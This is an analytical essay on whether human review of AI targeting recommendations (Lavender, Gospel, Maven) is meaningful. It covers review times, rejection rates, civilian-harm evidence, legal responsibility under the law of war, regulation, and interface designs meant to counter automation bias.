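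The 20-second figure has less independent support than the number of headlines suggests. The Washington Times (2024) reports that Abraham relied on six unnamed officers and gave their accounts to the Guardian, so the Guardian's report and his own are not independent. The Guardian attributes the figure to one source, who was describing the time he personally spent. Fortune reports that the officers described spending only seconds on each target, which is consistent with the figure, but it could not verify their accounts. The figure is therefore best read as one officer's estimate of his own habit, though other officers may have done the same.

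Judging by his own numbers, the volume of work does not seem to have forced him to hurry. He said he handled dozens of targets a day. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. He could have spent five minutes on each and finished in five hours, unless other duties filled the day. Twenty people working 12-hour shifts could review the whole list of 37,000 names in 26 days, spending ten minutes on each.

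Gospel raises the same doubt about time pressure. Amoroso and colleagues quote a claim that automation took the targeting division from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and a source who said there was "no time to delve deep into the target". Staff reportedly worked through the recommendations with a checklist, and others checked the targets again before each attack but did not have to spend long on them. Yet Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a newspaper report in which an Israeli colonel said, four days after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, that AI was helping the army assemble new targets faster than it could attack them. If the colonel was right, the staff were rushing to add to a backlog, and the army could have reviewed each target more slowly without carrying out fewer strikes.

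### What is known about the screens

The public accounts cover pace much more than interfaces. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that the Maven Smart System combines many data feeds in one display, with yellow boxes around potential targets and blue boxes around no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. The blue boxes steer operators away from a strike, so presentation does not always favour acceptance. According to Manson, the targeter could click to accept a target and saw little explanation.

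Much less is public about Lavender and Gospel. Lavender produced scores and a list of names. According to RUSI, a British defence think tank, Gospel recommended locations of militants for brigades or divisions to target. None of these accounts describes how the names were sorted on the officer's screen, whether approval was preselected, how many clicks a rejection took or how easily the officer could reach the raw intelligence.

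The Israeli reports therefore support the third step of the argument but barely test the first. An officer who believed that the list was an order could have approved a name every 20 seconds from a sheet of paper. Better buttons would not have helped much, although a screen that opened the intelligence file before accepting an answer might have made the file harder to skip. The Maven account is a little more informative about design, since the targeter could not see the reasons for the machine's recommendations. But people have mostly inferred that the screen caused the approvals from how quick they were, and orders, habit or well-founded trust could also have made them quick.

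### Minutes per target

If a cell of 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts had to review all 5,000 targets that Maven can reportedly process in a day, it would have 240 hours in total, or just under three minutes per target. The number of reviewers is an assumption, since the real figure isn't public. At the earlier rate of 1,000 targets a day, the same cell would have had more than 14 minutes per target. The command would need 100 reviewers to spend that long on each target at the new rate.

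Three minutes per case is an average, and reviewers don't have to divide the time evenly. If 4,500 of the 5,000 cases are easy and take 30 seconds each, about 25 minutes remain for each of the other 500. This works only if reviewers can tell which cases are hard. If the software sorts cases by its own confidence, it will put its most confident mistakes in the easy pile.

A long review can also be a formality. A reviewer who spends an hour reading a file that contains only supporting evidence may become more certain without becoming better able to spot an error. Review time is more useful for showing which checks could not have happened. Nobody can question an analyst, open the original recording and look at a recent image in 20 seconds, so a 20-second approval can't have included all three. If a particular mistake could only be discovered by doing all three, the approval was a formality for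 that mistake.

### Rejection rates

A low rejection rate alone does not show whether operators are catching errors. Suppose they reject 20 of 1,000 recommendations. If 10 recommendations were wrong, the operators may have caught them all, but if 100 were wrong, they caught at most 20. The rejection rate becomes informative once someone has measured the error rate, because dividing the first by the second gives an upper limit on the share of errors the operators caught.

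The share of names that reviewers rejected would be a useful test of the Israeli accounts. If Lavender was wrong 10% of the time, reviewers who caught nearly all of its mistakes would have rejected nearly one name in ten. A rejection rate of 1% would mean that they missed at least nine mistakes in ten. To support its claim that analysts worked independently, the army could release the rejection rate and an estimate of Lavender's error rate.

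A high rejection rate doesn't by itself prove that operators are reviewing recommendations carefully. An operator who rejects every tenth recommendation to look careful will reject about 10% of both the right and the wrong ones. The rejection rate might satisfy an auditor, but the review has added delay without making the approved recommendations any more accurate.

### What civilian harm can show about review

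Figures for civilian deaths are easier to find than catch rates, and critics have used them to argue that AI has made targeting worse. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises an analysis that the Intercept published with Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Maven's image-recognition software reached Somalia in December 2017. Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes there in the two years before and 153 in the two years after. The minimum estimate of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79.

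Most of that increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven (roughly nine of 64) to more than one in five (a little over 30 of 153), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The rules for human approval changed shortly before Maven arrived. Strikes had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The Trump administration loosened that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. A reviewer with a lower standard to meet will approve more strikes with or without AI, so the figures can't be used to separate the software's effect from that of the rules. The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough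 cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The figures also don't support the claim that AI has made strikes safer. Palantir, responding to the Intercept and Airwars, called Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

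Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was about who was in it, and confirming the detection would not have revealed that. Because the observers had missed the vehicle, the commander probably had little earlier observation to compare it with. The published account doesn't include what else he saw or how long he had, so it doesn't establish that his approval was a formality. It does show how software can add a possible target when people know least about it.

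Outsiders often can't find out whether AI played any part in a strike. Airwars asked Central Command about a strike on 2 February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A spokesperson said an investigation had found no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting. According to Moore, Maven helped find targets for more than 85 strikes that February. Both statements could be true, but nobody outside the military can check them. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told The Independent in *'We want to use it for everything'* that states have a responsibility to know whether they used AI in a strike, and that commanders should have access to the intelligence behind a strike so they can directly question the choice of target.

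The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The commission's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, which hold the records that could test the claim. Briseño (2026) reports in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials a week after the hearing, concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that this may have led to faulty operations.

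The worst strike in these disputes may not have involved AI. On 28 February 2026, an American missile hit a girls' school at Minab in southern Iran. *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* (Common Dreams) puts the dead at 155, while *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* (Mehr News Agency, Iran) puts them at more than 170. Mehr quotes a US senator who saw no reason to believe that AI had been involved in targeting during the war but wanted to know for a fact. Central Command has since said that it uses AI tools in the campaign, but this doesn't establish that it used them for this strike.

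The senator worried about a school being bombed because nobody had observed it and the data was ten years old. Old data can make human review fail whether or not software chose the target. A reviewer who has only the old file will probably approve the strike, whether the review takes 20 seconds or an hour, but one who also checks a recent image may notice that a building has become a school.

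## Responsibility and law

Suppose an operator using Screen B accepts the label "Rocket launcher" for the pipe lorry, and the strike kills the driver. The screen had preselected Accept, and rejecting the recommendation required a twelve-field form. The drone image took 30 seconds to load and study. A commander had authorised the operator to fire, a company had designed the screen, and a ministry had bought it because it raised acceptance of recommendations from 70% to 94%.

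Who should answer for the death depends partly on the kind of responsibility in question. A court can convict a person, a state can owe compensation, an army can discipline a soldier, and the public can blame whoever is most visible. These consequences may fall on different parties, and a state can break the law of war even when no individual has committed a crime.

### What attackers have to do

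The main treaty rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers this duty likely to be customary law, which binds even states that have not joined it.

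"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Sari and Evans (2026) write in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that a headquarters choosing the time and place of a strike must be more certain of its target than a patrol returning fire in an ambush. Commanders must consider information they could reasonably have obtained as well as what they already have. A drone image one click away would usually count as reasonably obtainable, unless the brigade is under rocket fire and there is no time to look.

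Attackers must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm as far as feasible. Suppose one rocket would destroy the launcher, but the example screen has filled in two. Firing both could breach this duty even if the expected harm is not "excessive" under the proportionality rule. That rule limits the harm that remains after precautions and does not excuse harm the attacker could easily have avoided.

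Lawyers judge these decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. A commander who checked properly may therefore have complied with the law even if the target turned out to be a decoy. Failing to check may break the law even if the strike hits a real launcher.

### The commander

On the traditional view, the commander is responsible for a strike regardless of how the interface presented the recommendation. Sari and Evans defend this position using a fictional case from a set of AI ethics cards that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped to develop. In the case, software recommends an urgent strike based on flawed data or analysis about civilian movements, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. The software neither flags its uncertainty nor explains its recommendation, and the card suggests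 that the commander might have reconsidered if it had done so.

Sari and Evans agree that software should provide this information, but they write that its absence "does not in any way diminish the commander's obligations". In their view, a commander can lawfully use such a system either by relying on its output, if there is good reason to think the software meets the legal standard, or by having staff review the output. They consider attacking without either assurance no better than flipping a coin. Commanders don't have to test the software personally, because they can rely on the people who developed, tested and reviewed it.

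This view gives commanders a reason to ask how a screen affects their staff. The commander in the lorry case could have ordered analysts to open the image, slowed the pace or refused to use Screen B. If commanders could escape responsibility by blaming the layout, they would have an incentive to stay ignorant of its effects.

The commander may have been misled too. If the vendor reported high acceptance rates and nobody had measured how often operators caught bad recommendations, a commander who asked sensible questions and received confident answers may have acted reasonably. The commander would then not be legally responsible, and if nobody else was held responsible, the interface might remain unchanged.

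Sari and Evans could reply that a commander who doesn't understand why the software recommends a strike shouldn't rely on it. This argument is convincing for a planned strike but harder to apply to a brigade under fire with no other source of information. They concede that reviewing every output by hand would slow targeting to human speed and cast doubt on the point of having the software.

### The operator and the moral crumple zone

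After a failure, the public may first blame the analyst who pressed Accept and only later consider the commander. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which a reactor partly melted down. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed "human error". A presidential commission recommended better interface design, but it also wrote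 that the accident would have been minor except for human failures.

In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's original automatic braking. Prosecutors nevertheless charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) gives the military example of the American strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military punished personnel, but according to the paper, nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the systems that had led to the attack. The strike took place in 2015, before Maven existed, so blame can fall on people near the bottom of the hierarchy even without AI.

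Two papers on operators and automation try to measure the gap between blame and influence. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) considers a control room whose alert system is so much better than the operator that a rational operator would always follow it. This operator doesn't affect the result and, by the paper's measure, has no causal responsibility for it. An earlier paper on the same method, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), warns that insisting on a human in the loop can leave someone accountable for results they barely influence. An analyst who signs off on every strike as a formality is in much the same position, since they have almost no effect on which strikes happen.

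But an operator's lack of influence may be the operator's own fault. An analyst who could have opened the drone image but never did has contributed nothing to the decision, and the driver's family might complain about exactly that. An analyst who sees the pipes and presses Accept anyway can't blame the decision on the button's colour. Excusing operators completely might also make them less careful, since the flight-simulation study that Cummings cites linked accountability with checking.

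Elish's article is about how the public assigns blame, mainly in the United States. It leaves legal liability aside and does not argue that operators are always innocent. She gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing anything was wrong, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. A strike that makes headlines the next morning is more likely to produce a crumple zone, because the person who approved it is easy to identify and the software's records may stay secret for years.

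*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) offers a fairer way to judge an analyst, by examining what the job demanded. If a unit tells analysts to check every target but also praises those who clear the most, it has given them conflicting duties. Blaming an analyst for choosing speed would then be at least partly unfair, though much depends on how obvious the mistake was.

### The people who designed and bought the screen

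Elish's cases suggest extending responsibility to the people who set up the choice. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technology for managing disasters, draws on the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci to describe the gaps that can otherwise appear. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, or nobody in a position to prevent the harm. Screen B could easily produce the last of these, because the analyst sees the lorry but only the designer, who never sees it, can move the button. The paper also describes an alternative, distributed responsibility, in which people at every stage share responsibility and investigators can trace who did what.

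Wolf gives this idea some legal support by dividing target verification into stages, most of which come before an operator sees a name or a yellow box. Humans first decide which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets, how to sort them, and which features to sort by. The software then classifies a particular vehicle and locates it. A mistake at any stage can kill a civilian, so Wolf argues that attackers must take precautions at every stage, and that precautions outside the operator's role are sometimes necessary to comply with the law. On the example screen, those precautions would include the choice of a 60% cut-off.

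However, Article 57 applies to people who "plan or decide upon" an attack, and only a broad reading would include a company engineer who set the cut-off a year earlier in another country. The engineer may not have known that anyone would use the screen in a valley full of lorries. A staff officer who keeps that cut-off for this valley is much closer to planning the attack.

Sharing responsibility widely can also leave everyone with an excuse. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this "the problem of many hands", and Elish notes that the number of programmers and executives behind the Therac-25 made it hard to see which individuals mattered most. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, recommend naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets. This prevents the excuse, but a named officer with no control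 over the screen could easily become a crumple zone, blamed for failures the screen caused. It would be better to name people for the decisions they control, with one person accountable for the strike, another for the cut-off, and another for putting Screen B into service despite its catch rate of 10%.

Holding one of these people responsible does not make the others less responsible. The ministry official who bought Screen B because of its acceptance rate can deserve serious blame, and the commander still has the same duty to verify the target. Whoever knew about the catch rate and could easily have changed the screen has the weakest excuse, and that may well be someone who was far from the valley.

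### Whether a screen can change what is reasonable

The reasonable-commander standard depends on what the commander could know, which increasingly depends on software. In the Lieber Institute's *Designing for Reasonableness* (2024), Klonowska argues that reasonableness is better understood as a product of people, software and procedures working together. According to Klonowska, lawyers have treated it as a personal quality that comes from experience, training and good faith. They have debated whether the imagined commander should think like a soldier or an ordinary citizen.

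Interface design may make the same commander more or less likely to decide reasonably. Klonowska suggests that software offering several courses of action may encourage people to question them, while software offering only one is more likely to discourage questioning. She also warns that accuracy figures from controlled tests can lend legitimacy to a system and then to every target it proposes. An investigator may later be unable to establish what information was available at the time, because the software selected from a mass of data that nobody involved had seen.

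Her argument reveals an awkward incentive for states to buy software that hides doubts, since doing so could protect their commanders. Suppose two brigades each strike a lorry carrying pipes. The first brigade's screen showed the drone image and a confidence score of 55%, while the second's showed only "Rocket launcher". If an investigator asks only whether each commander acted reasonably on what the screen showed, the second commander has the better defence.

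Existing law partly addresses interface steering because it requires commanders to seek information they could reasonably obtain. A reasonable commander who sees a label with no score or image should wonder why. Sari and Evans would go further and treat reliance on an unexplained recommendation as a breach of duty. But these duties help only if commanders can tell that information is missing, and a filter that hides a nearby market or a better target gives them no sign of the omission. Klonowska's approach is useful in those cases because it directs an inquiry to the people who chose the filter. However, a commander could use it to avoid personal responsibility by arguing that only the arrangement was unreasonable. Klonowska thinks human judgment still matters for assigning responsibility.

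Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht, shares Woodcock's worry that commanders can let numbers on a screen replace legal judgment and treat proportionality as arithmetic. She traces the habit to the Vietnam War. More recently, American forces used "non-combatant casualty cut-off values". A strike expected to kill more civilians than the cut-off needed approval from a more senior officer. Reported cut-offs went as high as 30, and the Pentagon had dropped the practice from its doctrine by 2018.

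Suppose a screen shows "Expected civilian deaths: 4. Limit: 10." Because the strike is within the limit, a commander might approve it without asking whether waiting an hour would prevent all four deaths. If waiting was feasible, the commander has failed to take a precaution that the law requires, and the number made that precaution easier to overlook. Dorsey thinks the limit also acts as an anchor, so commanders start to see any figure below it as acceptable.

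Defenders of the cut-off values can reply that the values were meant to send hard cases to senior officers, not to set how many deaths were lawful. A number can also be easier to challenge than a word. The example screen describes expected harm as "low", which could mean one death or eight, while a legal adviser who reads "4" has a specific estimate to question. Dorsey argues mainly from law and history, and doesn't measure whether commanders who see a figure take fewer precautions than those who see a description. The argument is probably strongest against showing a figure next to a limit, because the two together can seem to settle whether the strike is lawful.

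### Which rules mention the interface

The law of war requires certain decisions but has no rule about the interface people use to make them. Other texts mention interfaces or automation bias. The table compares four of them with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews of new weapons. The last row covers the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, as it stood on 18 December 2025.

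| Text | Does it cover the example screen? | What it requires | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, Additional Protocol I | Doubtful, because the software only recommends | A legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare | Yes, for states that joined |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Only if the screen is part of a weapon system | Interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear ways to turn functions on and off | Yes, within the Pentagon |
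| Political Declaration of 2023 | Yes | Training that helps personnel avoid automation bias | No |
| EU AI Act | No, because of its military exemption | A ban on some manipulative AI, and human oversight of high-risk systems | Yes, for civilian uses |
| GGE on LAWS draft | Only if the weapon can fire without the operator | Measures against automation bias, and understandable interfaces | No |

Whether Article 36 applies depends on the meaning of "means or method of warfare". Sari and Evans discuss the same terms in connection with precautions, and conclude that software which merely informs a commander's decision is neither. They think it could count as a method if it sent targets straight to weapons with no decision in between. Although they don't go further, their reasoning suggests that the case for a legal review is stronger when operators scrutinize recommendations less, because an operator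 who approves everything is arguably making no real decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways avoid the problem by recommending that the Pentagon make such reviews mandatory for decision-support systems. A review would still cover only whether some or all uses of the system would be unlawful, so Screen B could pass because a careful operator can use it lawfully.

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that find potential targets and point them out to an operator, so the directive should cover a console like the Patriot's. Rosen and Anderson-Samways find that it does not cover decision-support systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. A company could therefore face different rules for two nearly identical screens if only one is part of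 a weapon.

Even where the directive applies, its interface requirements would not rule out Screen B. The directive requires designers to make the system's condition and controls clear, and a large green button that is already selected is easy to understand and activate. Designers do not have to show that the layout leaves operators able to reject bad advice.

Pentagon guidance on human-system integration comes closer to addressing the problem. A 2022 acquisition instruction requires programmes to plan for the people who will use a system, and the Pentagon's AI office has issued guidance on testing how people and AI-enabled systems work together. This guidance is not limited to weapons, so testers could apply it to decision-support software and might discover how Screen B affects operators. But it is guidance on what to test rather than a standard, and it sets no minimum catch rate.

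The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched and more than 30 states have endorsed, applies to military AI in general. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve the use of AI, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. This treats the bias mainly as a fault in users. Training may help, but an army could follow this advice and still give its operators an interface that steers them toward the AI's recommendations.

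### The European contrast

The EU AI Act goes further, but it does not cover armed forces. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour when this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can be to another person, so the ban could in principle protect someone in the lorry driver's position. A civilian version of the screen that learns from each operator, and moves evidence out of reach when the operator becomes suspicious, might well be illegal. A green button almost certainly would not be, because the ban applies only to techniques that seriously affect a person's ability to make an informed decision.

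For high-risk civilian systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the Act requires a design that allows effective human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output. Unlike the Political Declaration, the Act puts part of the burden on the company that makes the product.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that makes both hiring and targeting software may therefore have to guard against automation bias only in the hiring software. According to the Act's preamble, public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. One reason is that international law already contains rules on verification and proportionality, which have no equivalent in hiring. But those rules govern the attack and leave interface design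 to the state.

### The UN talks after November 2026

The UN draft of December 2025 is unusual in covering both automation bias and interfaces. It calls on states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" and to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". Both provisions use the word "should", and both apply only to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. Of the four arrangements for the example screen, probably only the veto would qualify. The draft would not apply under consent, where the interface has the most influence over a human decision.

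The wording has since changed, so the December text is good evidence of what states were willing to discuss but not of what they finally agreed. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the expert group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep the draft's references to preventing and mitigating bias.

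On 21 November 2026, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts two more years to work out an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, and some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one country can block the result. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief calling the outcome both a "significant achievement" and a glass half full or half empty.

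A strong treaty on autonomous weapons could still leave most targeting screens unregulated. It might even encourage armies to add an Accept button to systems it would otherwise cover, which would make the quality of the human decision matter more.

### How far the law binds developers

Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that the law of war mainly addresses states, even though developers' assumptions and priorities shape how military users assess a situation. A state is responsible for the conduct of developers in uniform because they work for it, but companies are harder to hold responsible under this law.

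Sari and Evans describe how British law might apply to interface designers. The Geneva Conventions require states to "respect and ensure respect" for the law, and Britain accepts that this duty extends to the conduct of people and companies within its jurisdiction. If a company acts under the Ministry of Defence's instructions, direction or control, Britain is responsible for what the company does. That could cover a contractor's engineer who changes the screen at a commander's request. Britain can also refuse an export licence if there is a clear risk that a customer will use the product for serious violations. Non-binding UN and OECD guidelines also call for businesses to respect the law of war.

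Individuals who work for companies can also commit crimes. Under Britain's Geneva Conventions Act 1957, it is an offence to help someone commit a grave breach, which includes launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. This knowledge requirement makes the offence less useful against bad interfaces. If Screen B misleads a commander into believing that the lorry is a launcher, the commander has probably not committed that crime, so there is no crime for the designer to have assisted. Prosecution therefore becomes harder the more completely a screen deceives its user. A designer who only wanted a higher acceptance rate is unlikely to face a war crimes court, though the position would be different for one who meant civilians to die.

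These rules mostly concern how a system is used and have little to do with its design. Article 36 applies when a government studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, and perhaps when it funds someone else's work, but not when a company develops one with its own money. Sari and Evans conclude that a company may build a system that no law-abiding army could use. They want the Ministry of Defence to work out what the law requires and tell companies early, before either side has paid for a product that needs rebuilding. In practice, the contract may restrict a developer more than the Geneva Conventions do.

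A developer that tries to restrict how its product is used may meet resistance. Anthropic, whose Claude model the military has used with Maven, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

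The case was about national security and procurement, and it did not decide who is responsible for a mistaken strike. But the government's argument depends on developers having influence over what their systems do after delivery. If that influence is large enough to count as a security risk, a developer can't easily claim to be too remote to share responsibility for how it uses that influence. A state that insists on using a system without the developer's restrictions also has fewer grounds for blaming the developer when someone uses it badly.

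## Interfaces designed to keep the operator deciding

A developer who wants operators to judge each recommendation for themselves could change the example screen so that they record their own answer before seeing the software's, compare several options, or read the evidence against the top one. Accepting a recommendation could take as much effort as rejecting it, and high-risk strikes could have a minimum review time. The software could also do less when conditions differ from those its developers tested.

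Most of the evidence on these designs comes from civilian studies of people choosing meals, treating patients or diverting aircraft. The US Air Force's recent trials of AI planning tools measured how quickly the tools produced plans and how good the plans were, but did not compare these designs.

### Deciding before the advice appears

On a decide-first version of the example screen, the drone image opens with no label or score. "Rocket launcher, 87%" appears only after the operator chooses "launcher", "something else" or "can't tell". The operator can still change the answer, but the software keeps the original as well. Researchers call this type of design a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think about a decision before they can complete it.

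In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such features on 199 people recruited online. Participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

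| | Correct answers, all questions | Correct answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on the same questions. Forcing also seems to have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, the averages imply a drop from 72% to about 67% correct. The three forcing features did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait.

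The more participants liked and trusted their version, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. An army that chose between interfaces based on operators' preferences could easily pick the wrong one.

Having operators decide before they see an AI's recommendation does not remove its influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate, saw an AI's, and then gave a final answer, which on average fell about halfway between the two. In the final answer, their own estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had a weight of 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. A screen that asks operators to decide first might therefore be less effective with a 90-second timer.

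Asking operators for a separate first answer also takes time, but developers may get some of the benefit by showing the advice last. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 emergency medical providers a limited time to decide on treatment for 12 simulated patients. The providers made more correct decisions when a display showed both a summary of the patient's condition and a recommendation than when they had no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many providers had already formed a view, and decisions took no longer than without AI.

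### Several options, and evidence on both sides

A multiple-option version of the example screen might offer "fire two rockets", "fire one" and "send the drone for another look", with none highlighted. The largest recent test on professionals suggests, surprisingly, that this would not make operators think more.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 critical care physicians to treat patients in six difficult written cases. An expert panel had already rated every possible treatment. Physicians chose the top-rated treatment in 56.3% of decisions when the AI recommended a single treatment, 47.9% when it offered two or three to consider, 42.9% when it listed treatments to avoid, and 47.1% when it gave no advice. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the list of treatments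 to avoid was statistically significant.

The physicians would have scored 31.8% if they had always followed the single recommendation. They did better partly because they adjusted poor advice by choosing a treatment close to the one recommended. Some who saw several options were frustrated by conflicting suggestions with similar confidence.

An operator could adjust a strike in the same way, by firing one rocket instead of two or waiting ten minutes. But the result may not apply to identifying a target, because an operator deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher or a lorry has no intermediate answer to choose.

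Tim Miller, a computer scientist, objects that cognitive forcing still explains only the machine's choice and gives people no useful information about the alternatives. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes software that gives evidence for and against each possibility without recommending one. The example screen would show two columns, "launcher" and "lorry", each listing the evidence for and against it.

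Tests of this idea have had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that it improved accuracy and reduced reliance on wrong advice, though participants also rejected slightly more good advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement, and its participants made little use of the evidence.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) may explain why an accuracy score can miss the effect. In the study, 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Accuracy was much the same whether they got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, only evidence from it, or no help. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before answering yes, and adding an explanation lowered that threshold further. People who saw only evidence kept roughly the same threshold as those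 without AI, though they took 48.5 seconds per answer, compared with 28.9 for those given a plain recommendation. Knowing more about the task improved people's accuracy but did not prevent the shift in their threshold.

People without AI were reluctant to answer yes, so lowering their threshold for yes may have corrected some of their errors. On a targeting screen, though, a lower threshold would have the same drawback as the large green Accept button.

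### Helping before there is a decision to make

Software can also help people prepare for a decision. In Zhang (2025), *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator had to choose where to land when they couldn't reach their destination. One version of the software recommended airports during the emergency. Another gave hints throughout the flight about problems at nearby airports, a third did both, and a fourth only displayed the data.

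In one scenario, the software rated Hanover as the best airport because it ignored heavy traffic there. Pilots who got only recommendations chose Hanover significantly more often than those who saw only the data. Pilots who got hints, with or without recommendations, fell in between. Pilots who got only recommendations decided no faster than those who got hints, because they had to work out whether to believe the recommendations. In another scenario, pilots who had received hints decided faster when a recommendation confirmed the plan they had already made. Only about eight pilots tested each version, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

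On the example screen, the software could do the equivalent by marking which roads lorries use, when the market opens and how old each image is, starting hours before a launcher appears. An analyst who already knows about the building site is more likely to consider that an object labelled "Rocket launcher" next to it might be pipes.

### Equal effort and minimum review times

To make accepting and rejecting a recommendation take equal effort, designers can start with two buttons of the same size, neither preselected. If rejecting requires a written reason, accepting should too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, along with auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

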